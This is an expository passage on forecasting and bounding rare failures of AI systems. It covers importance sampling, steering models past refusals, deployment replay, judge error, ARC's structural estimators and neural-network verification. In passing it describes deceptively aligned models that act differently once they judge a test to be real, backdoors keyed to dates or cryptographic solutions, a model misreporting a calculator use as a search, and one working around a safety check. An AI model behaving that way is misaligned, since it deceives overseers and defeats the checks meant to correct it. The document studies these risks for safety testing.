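Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which researchers can compute directly from the model. But a model could give the same help in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only about 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but the failures were much more common than in the other tests, and the largest deployment set had only 10,000 queries.

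They also tested the method on power-seeking and similar behaviour, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of the model choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases the method was only slightly better than the baseline, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

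Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes using a few thousand queries to calculate the risk over millions. However, the experiments used at most 100,000 distinct queries per substance, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries.

### Making failures common on purpose

Jones and colleagues needed elicitation probabilities for their forecasts, and a small probability takes many samples to measure directly. Importance sampling requires fewer. The tester samples answers from an altered model that fails often, then weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

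Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x to a certain query, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model's failure probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

P(harm) = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The expression on the right is an average over answers from the altered model, with each harmful answer weighted by p(x)/q(x). A tester can estimate this average by drawing k answers from the altered model, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by k. The estimate is correct on average, as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer the real one can.

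Suppose the grid controller gives a particular bad command with a probability of one in 100,000 in a certain situation, and an altered copy gives it one time in ten. The command's weight is 0.00001/0.1, or one in 10,000. A thousand samples from the copy would include about 100 bad commands, so the estimate would be (100 × 0.0001)/1,000, or the correct one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need about ten million samples for the same precision.

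The estimate is unreliable when the altered copy rarely produces one of the failures. Suppose the controller has another bad command, with a probability of nine in 100,000, that the copy gives only once in a million samples. The true total is now one in 10,000. But 999 times out of 1,000, a run of a thousand samples will miss the other command, and the tester will report a tenth of the real risk. In the remaining case, a single sample with a weight of 90 will push the estimate up to 9%. These errors balance out over many runs, but any single run will be far off.

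Angell and colleagues build the altered model by steering. They compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and partly remove it while the model writes. This makes the model less likely to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the altered model less like the real one, so the weights become more erratic. To limit this, they can blend the two models or switch back to the real one after the first few words. An automatic search picks the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

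They compared the results with direct counts from their test of 10,000 random answers to each request. In that test, even Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five models, gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of the requests. Importance sampling generally matched the direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Because these estimates take less computation, it became practical to test how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The first estimate is too small to confirm with 10,000 samples, but direct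 sampling on a subset of 100 requests supported the general finding that wording matters. In 100 tries per wording, Llama gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests as originally worded and for 61% with the worst rewording.

This makes a precise estimate for one query much less useful than it appears. Angell and colleagues therefore used the estimates for some rewordings to forecast the highest probability among the others, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was probably easier than real use, though, because a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The forecast also couldn't exceed the highest probability in the sample, because they didn't extrapolate beyond the range they had observed. They suggest combining their estimates with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues, which would address this limit.

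A newer method, described in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), estimates the rates of rarer failures. It starts from two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. The training changed the probability of each next word. ALE reverses that change and keeps going in the same direction until the failure becomes common. In the paper's main example, a model has learned to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through how long it takes to run. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison instead.

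At the chosen strength of reversal, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. ALE uses the probabilities of the words in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate is falling at that point, then extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the safely trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, for which direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

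Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same runs. It was more accurate than the straight line for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer pieces that could fail in several ways, it was sometimes far off, much as with the controller that had two bad commands, while the straight line avoided the largest errors. However, when the line is extended a long way, a 10% error in its slope can change the answer by a factor of two or three.

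### Simulating rare events in physical systems

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars and robots. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles that make each other worse. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and dangerous situations are so rare that most of the data contain almost no information about them.

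Importance sampling can help here too. A tester who simulates storms a hundred times more often than they occur gives each storm failure a weight of one in a hundred. Splitting, another standard technique, suits failures that build up in stages. Suppose a blackout requires four events in a row, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance once the previous one has happened. The overall probability is one in 100 million, so direct simulation would take an average of 100 million runs to produce one blackout.

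With splitting, the tester runs 10,000 simulations, saves the about 100 that reach the first event, and starts another 10,000 from those saved states. Repeating this for all four events takes 40,000 runs. Multiplying the four measured fractions estimates the overall probability, with a typical error of roughly 20% if the restarted runs are varied enough.

Splitting works well for a cascade of overloaded lines, where each stage shows in the readings. It would miss a failure in which a neural network goes from normal operation to a disastrous command in a single step. The tester would keep the runs with overloaded lines and discard the others, including any in which the network was about to fail.

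Every simulated estimate also depends on how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator gives a protective relay a one-in-10,000 chance of sticking when the real chance is one in 1,000, its estimate of the probability of a blackout that requires two relays to stick independently will be a hundred times too low. He and colleagues warn that simulation may underestimate risk for this reason, while real-world testing costs too much and puts people in danger. They suggest using measured distributions for things that don't react to the machine, such as the weather, and assuming a reasonable worst case for things that do, such as people trying to break its safety measures.

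### Forecasting from real traffic

All of these estimates depend on test inputs that resemble those in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment distributions are the same, but say that people may adapt their queries to the model in practice. The earlier bound for distributional shift shows how fragile this assumption is. A forecast about the riskiest 0.001% of queries means little if 0.01% of deployment queries come from situations that the test left out. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton have worked on estimating the chance that a random input triggers a failure, partly by examining the model's internal activity.

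A simple way to get realistic inputs is to reuse those people have already sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write one instead. An automatic grader then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts for the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

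OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often behaviours would occur after a model's release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the forecasts correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only banned content, such as some sexual material. For those behaviours, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

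But for GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Many rates had barely moved, but for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, the forecasts beat that assumption in eight cases. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

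Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They calculate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfect copy of the product. This suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate, at least while users keep asking similar things.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked whether conversations were real or tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests as tests. Replay therefore removes one of the main weaknesses of red-teaming, but only for situations that people have already brought to the model.

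OpenAI says its replay experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The grid controller would make about five errors a day at that rate. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, which would be importance sampling over inputs. OpenAI still considers red-teaming and separate work on tail risk necessary.

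A grid company could replay its recorded sensor readings to a new controller in the same way. The company would learn which command the new controller gives first, but the later readings in the log depend on what the old controller did, so it would need a simulator to find out what happens next. Its logs would also contain few emergencies and probably no attack designed for the new controller.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

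Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure. People are too slow to label millions of answers, so researchers usually have another language model do it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the judge's mistakes affect the result. If the true failure rate is R, the judge catches a share t of real failures and it wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, then

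measured rate = tR + f(1 − R) = f + (t − f)R.

Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. A model that fails once in a million answers would have a measured failure rate of 0.100095%, and a model that never fails would have one of 0.1%. Nearly all of the first model's measured rate comes from the judge's false alarms. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it only estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's answers, including false alarms.

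Feng and colleagues correct for this by estimating t and f from a small set of answers labelled by people. They then set a stricter pass mark that allows for the uncertainty in both estimates, so a model above the permitted failure rate rarely passes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a judge. Combining labels this way is sensible for common failures. In one example, Feng and colleagues test whether a model fails less than 25% of the time, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. For a one-in-a-million failure, though, the tester would have to know f to within about one in a million, which takes about a billion human labels if f is one in 1,000.

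Having people check everything the judge flags is more practical. Ten million answers from the model above would produce about 10,000 flags, of which nine or ten would be real failures. A small team could review them in a few weeks, but even this may be too much work for ordinary products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 automated judges used by the education company MagicSchool, reports that a false alarm rate as low as 1% overwhelmed the people reviewing the flags. MagicSchool made its judges less sensitive and used a collection of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases.

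Human review doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues give no error rate for their judge, and accept that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that a judge misses. OpenAI's checks share this problem, because one grader measured both the forecasts and the real rates. If it misses a kind of deception in the replays, it will probably miss it in real use too, and the forecast will look accurate.

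Some failures can be identified without a language model as a judge. In the password example, Reichherzer and colleagues used a short program that reads the code and always gives the same verdict on the same code. A grid simulator can calculate whether a command overloads a line. Failures in physical control may therefore be easier to judge than failures in conversation, if a simulator can calculate the harm.

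### Undefined failures and long tasks

Testers have to define a failure before they can estimate its probability. Jones and colleagues chose their target sentences and questions in advance, and Angell and colleagues needed examples of bad behaviour to find a steering direction. OpenAI's replays are partly an exception, because an automated audit also searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list. Williams and colleagues found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the check afterwards.

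Long tasks are even harder because the importance-sampling weight is the product of the weights at every step, so small mismatches multiply. If the square of the weight averages 1.1 at each step, the square of the total weight averages about 14,000 after a hundred independent steps, and the number of samples needed can grow in proportion. A tester could alter the model for only the first few steps, but that may do little to encourage a failure that develops near the end. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations that also requires a model of how the user would respond, but they tested only single answers.

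An agent also needs something to act on during the test. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When a model was shown a real record and an imitated one and asked to pick the real one, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after they gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. The tasks were ordinary office work, though, and an imitator that draws on ordinary records may be much less convincing in a crisis.

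Splitting might suit agents better, since a tester could save a half-finished task and restart it many times. But it requires a measure of how close the task is to disaster, such as overloaded lines in a power grid. In the incident Peiris describes, a model tried 25 ways around a broken safety check. The number of workarounds might have worked as a measure, but someone would have had to think of counting them beforehand.

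## Can the risk be estimated from inside the network?

All the methods described so far start by running a system, or an altered copy of it, on particular inputs. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano now leads, proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. By 2026 this approach had worked better than sampling on some simple networks with random weights, but nobody has made it work on a trained network that is useful in practice.

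### Multiplying the parts of a failure

ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if it scores too high on twenty different measures at once. For each measure, an analyst finds a feature, meaning a pattern of activity inside the network, that pushes the score up. If each feature is active for one project in a hundred and the features are independent, the probability that all twenty are active together is

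(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

No amount of testing could measure this directly, but about ten thousand runs would be enough to measure how often each feature is active.

The estimate is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose one project in a million is for a weapons laboratory, and such a project activates all twenty features. Each feature could still be active 1% of the time, so the individual measurements would look the same. But the probability of a catastrophe would be at least one in a million, or 10³⁴ times the estimate. The analyst therefore has to understand why each feature becomes active, as well as how often.

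### The catastrophe detector

The calculation also needs a definition of catastrophe that a computer can apply. ARC assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a suggested action and outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. By default, ARC would use a weaker, trusted AI model as the detector and give it more time to think to compensate. The detector could question the stronger model that suggested the action about each part of its plan, run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

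If the detector is that good, an operator might prefer to run it on every action and block the bad ones. ARC assumes that this would cost too much, and adds that blocking an action in an emergency may be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. A grid controller may well be in that position. Developers would therefore use the detector to help measure and reduce the risk before deployment.

The detector is also a neural network, so ARC attaches it to the end of the model and treats the two as one network that outputs 1 or 0. The probability of catastrophe is then this network's average output over the input distribution.

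### Modelling the network layer by layer

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. ARC's simplest method for estimating the average output describes the activations at each layer with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many numbers at once. The method starts with the means and correlations of the inputs, calculates what the first layer would do to them, and replaces the result with the Gaussian that has the same means and correlations. It repeats this for each layer and ends with a probability that the output is 1.

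The replacement step can badly distort the tails. Many networks use an operation called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the input follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 about once in three billion times. The real output exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 times, so after a single operation the estimate is too low by a factor of about 90,000.

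ARC gives a counterexample that shows a deeper problem. Let h be a scrambled function that outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern the estimator can recognise.

1. The first layer takes the input x and passes on both x and h(x).
2. The second layer calculates h(x) again from x and outputs 1 if the two values match.

The two values always match, so the network always outputs 1. But the estimator can't account for how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and puts the probability of a match at 0.5. If a network made twenty such comparisons, each with a different scrambled function, and caused a catastrophe when all of them matched, the catastrophe would be certain, but the estimator would put its probability at about one in a million.

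A better estimator would account for the fact that both layers do the same calculation, which means modelling all the layers together. ARC found a problem with this approach too. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no input could produce, the estimator will give a network that checks its own work some chance of failing a check it always passes. If the model includes only combinations that real inputs produce, the estimate can't be above zero unless the estimator has, in effect, found a catastrophic input. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe on all N possible inputs or catastrophic on exactly one, and nobody can tell which. A sensible estimate of the risk is 1/(2N), but an estimator restricted to real combinations would usually have to give zero.

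For these reasons, ARC calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed. It suggests tracking summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, without requiring them to fit any one complete distribution.

### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this general approach with importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's top prediction for the next token was one particular target token.

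For each of eight types of input, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random strings through each model to find the true probabilities of its output tokens. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

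Two methods used importance sampling, favouring strings that made the target token more likely. One adjusted each position in the string separately, while the other also accounted for how tokens work in combination. The other two methods extrapolated from activations. The simpler fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then paired the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turned 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent.

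Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance much more than false alarm.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
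| Activations: bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activations: recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling: separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling: combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than the activation methods at every model size. On the four-layer model, its best version cut the loss of a single guess by 44%, compared with 18% for the best activation method. Even that version wasn't very accurate, since its loss of 1.48 is what a tester would get by overestimating every probability by a factor of about 11. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates for each target using the true probabilities of the other targets, which a real tester wouldn't have.

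The recombination method improved with many more runs but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the two parts of the activations were not really independent. This is the same weakness as in the example with twenty features, here in a real but tiny language model.

They remain interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit code called the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but estimating that code's probability is easy. The codes behave as if they were random, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

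### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has since concentrated on a narrower goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any type of network, some estimator that works from the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks of that type. Such an estimator must not rely on unexamined behaviour resembling examined behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's view of the programme, says that ARC has no precise definition of such "mechanistic" estimators.

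*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest success so far. (Hilton's 2024 co-author was a different Wu, Gabriel.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks in the paper had random weights, or connection strengths, so they had not learned anything.

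The method improves on the Gaussian one by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher ones are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the real distribution is from Gaussian. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. Their proof applies to networks of fixed depth with a slightly different type of unit.

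In experiments with 256 units per layer and equal amounts of arithmetic, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its time on other steps.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a threshold in a network with four hidden layers. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.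 This is an advance on the 2024 results, though on an easier kind of network.

Structural estimates can therefore beat sampling, but so far only for wide, fairly shallow, untrained networks. Training creates the kind of correlation that breaks the estimates. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its methods. The contest also uses random networks, and it offers at least $100,000 in prizes, according to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes the same task for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

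*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems by running it, but nobody can predict the rate from how the model works. Predicting that rate should be much easier than predicting a failure with a probability of one in a trillion, because most of the model's answers are correct.

### Could a rough estimate be enough?

ARC argues that the estimates don't have to be accurate. Its main concern is a deceptively aligned system, one that behaves well during training so that it can pursue harmful goals later. Such a system will sometimes mistake a test for real use and act on those goals. A harmless system would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because causing large-scale harm usually takes complicated, planned action. The deceptive system's failure rate should therefore be far higher, even if it is too low for any test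 to detect.

Suppose the harmless engineering assistant suggests a catastrophic action with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and a deceptive one does so with probability 10⁻¹² because it misjudges one test in a trillion. An estimate off by a factor of a billion would still be enough to tell them apart.

This argument is good for the engineering assistant but much weaker for a grid controller, which can cause a blackout by misreading a sensor. In Christiano's terms, that is a benign failure, and the argument covers only malign ones. An operator who needs a failure probability of a few in a trillion can't accept an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of a billion.

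Even a rough estimate may sometimes be impossible to calculate. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". A random assignment of true and false satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time. ARC's example has three clauses and five variables. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or about 67%, while a full count gives 20 of the 32 possible assignments, or 62.5%. The first figure is slightly too high because no two of these clauses can fail together. For formulas with thousands of variables, computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always tell whether a satisfying assignment exists, let alone how many there are. A neural network could contain such a formula and do something catastrophic whenever an input satisfied it.

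ARC accepts this but replies that the method doesn't have to work on every possible network. If the formula was chosen at random, the independent estimate is a reasonable guess because it is correct on average over random formulas. If training selected the formula for a purpose, the training process contained information about what it was selecting, which an estimator could use by following the training. ARC therefore hopes to start with an estimate for a random network and update it as training adds structure.

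ARC has no proof that this can work. The *Mike's-Eye View* says ARC doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Christiano puts the chance at less than 50% that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

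The detector may also miss some harms. If it has even a small chance of recognising each kind of catastrophe, a deceptive system's estimated rate should still be noticeably higher than a harmless one's. But if a deceptive system can identify a harmful action that the detector never recognises, it can choose that action every time and look perfectly safe. False alarms are also a problem. If the detector mistakes one ordinary action in a million for a catastrophe, the false alarms will hide a deceptive system's one-in-a-trillion rate of catastrophic actions.

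ARC hoped to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looks safe for the usual reasons or because the model made it look safe. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

The hardest case is a system that causes harm only on an input its testers cannot produce. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can imitate a date, though perhaps not convincingly, but they can't imitate the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved. If a system causes harm only after receiving a particular 256-bit solution, a random input of that length has about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of triggering it. This is far below the harmless assistant's 10⁻⁴⁰, so the dangerous system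 would look safer. Once somebody published the solution, the probability of harm could rise to nearly 100%.

ARC answers that the estimator needs as much information about future inputs as the AI system has, but it hasn't shown how to provide that information. When the real inputs aren't known, an estimator can learn their general pattern from samples. The *Mike's-Eye View* argues that this is safe because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. That seems reasonable for weather and electricity demand, but an enemy air force does try to fool the system it faces.

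### Training against the estimate

If developers had a good estimate of the risk, they could train the model to reduce it. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker can describe a kind of situation, or directly set some of the activity inside the network, without finding a complete input that makes the model fail. Training then penalises the model if it would probably do something unacceptable under those conditions. For example, if a system waits for the solution to a puzzle before misbehaving, the attacker could set the internal signal that means "the solution is correct" without solving the puzzle, and see what the model does next.

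ARC sees its estimators as one way to carry out this idea. In the Gaussian version, the attacker chooses the means and correlations of a distribution of inputs to maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developers train the model to reduce that probability. Wu and Hilton mention a related technique, latent adversarial training, which trains models against disturbances to their internal activations. It can work even when nobody can find an input that produces the disturbed activations.

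The attacker's changes to the activations need limits, because almost any network will misbehave if someone can set its activations to any values. A failure matters only if some real situation could produce similar activations. The attacker will miss real failures if the limits are too tight, but if they are too loose, training will make the model less capable in order to prevent failures that can't happen.

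Wu and colleagues have taken a first step towards training on structural estimates. They trained a small random network to imitate another without running either on any examples. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because their estimates are reliable only for random networks and the imitating network stopped being random as it learned. They hope the method could eventually teach a model to avoid a disaster that never appears in its training data.

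Training against an estimate can also make it less reliable. If the estimator detects some dangerous mechanisms and misses others, repeated training will remove the ones it detects and leave the rest. Christiano similarly warns about training against what people find by inspecting a model. He thinks developers who find one potential catastrophe and aren't confident in their tools should treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

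### Looking inside during training

Christiano bases his case for transparency (understanding what a network is computing) on the argument that a malign failure must use parts of the network that were already active in training. He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve maths problems. If the aliens only watch what the humans do, they may conclude that humans always solve the problems they get. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to be killed otherwise, and would run away at the first opportunity. The humans' thoughts on an ordinary day contain everything the aliens need to know, even if no human has ever escaped.

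An inspector who can do this has a big advantage over a tester, because the inspector doesn't have to guess which situation will trigger the failure. But one commenter on Christiano's argument objects that transparency is unlikely to provide a guarantee, since nobody can be sure the tools show every way a system might fail in a form people understand.

Cryptography supports this objection. In some simple networks, the planted faults that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described can stay hidden even from a tester who reads the entire network. The *Mike's-Eye View* reports that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch the network throughout training, while its structure is forming. A military buyer could not do this with only the finished weights, so it would need the developer's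 cooperation from the start.

Interpretability research, which tries to identify what the activity inside a network means, has produced useful tools for estimating the risk but not yet a reliable estimate. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns these features from ordinary data, which probably contain no catastrophes. ARC points out that a "lethality" feature could be very informative about the risk of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing ordinary activity, so the autoencoder would probably not learn it.

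The steering method of Angell and colleagues is probably the most practical contribution so far, although their estimates still come from sampled answers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that most interpretability work tries to detect misalignment or to understand how training produces it. The main exception is more ambitious research that aims for explanations strong enough to train against. He considers this research similar to ARC's programme but less likely to succeed.

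Finding a dangerous mechanism can show that the risk is higher than anyone thought. To show that the risk is below a few in a trillion, an inspector would also have to account for everything else in the network, which nobody can yet do for a large trained model.

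## What can be proved about a neural network's worst case?

Unlike sampling, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, however improbable. Formal verification, the attempt to produce such a proof, is the most direct route to a worst-case guarantee. Researchers have verified an image classifier with over a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only for small changes to single images. They have proved much less about language models.

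### Bounds and case splitting

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a specification, which here is a property the output must have for every input in the region. A program called a verifier looks for a proof that the property holds or for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks it. If the verifier runs out of time before finding either, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

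For example, a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method to check this, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x).
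3. The output lies between 0 and 2.

An upper bound of 2 can't prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though the output is the absolute value of x and its true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because the method treated both ReLUs as if they could equal 1 for the same x, when at least one of them is always zero. This kind of error never makes the bound too low, so any limit the method proves is true, though it may fail to prove some true limits.

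The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and the output lies in the same range. These cases cover every x, so the output never exceeds the limit of 1.5.

In a larger network, every ReLU may need its own split. A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

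A verifier can tighten its bounds, and so reduce the number of splits, by using sloping lines instead of fixed limits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and the upper bound is exactly 1, with no split. Lines aren't always enough to avoid a split. For the same range of x, ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5, but the best bound from lines like these is 0.75, so proving a limit of 0.6 still takes a split. The best modern verifiers calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

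### Aircraft collision avoidance in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft that it is "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored this advice in a table of over 2 GB, which was large for aircraft hardware. They were exploring whether 45 networks totaling under 3 MB could replace it. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

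Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if there were no failures, those tests would only support an upper bound of about two in a million on the failure probability.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. As it searches for an input that breaks the specification, it lets some ReLUs temporarily have the wrong output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often had only one possible state.

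| Specification | Networks | Result | Run time, excluding timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
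| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

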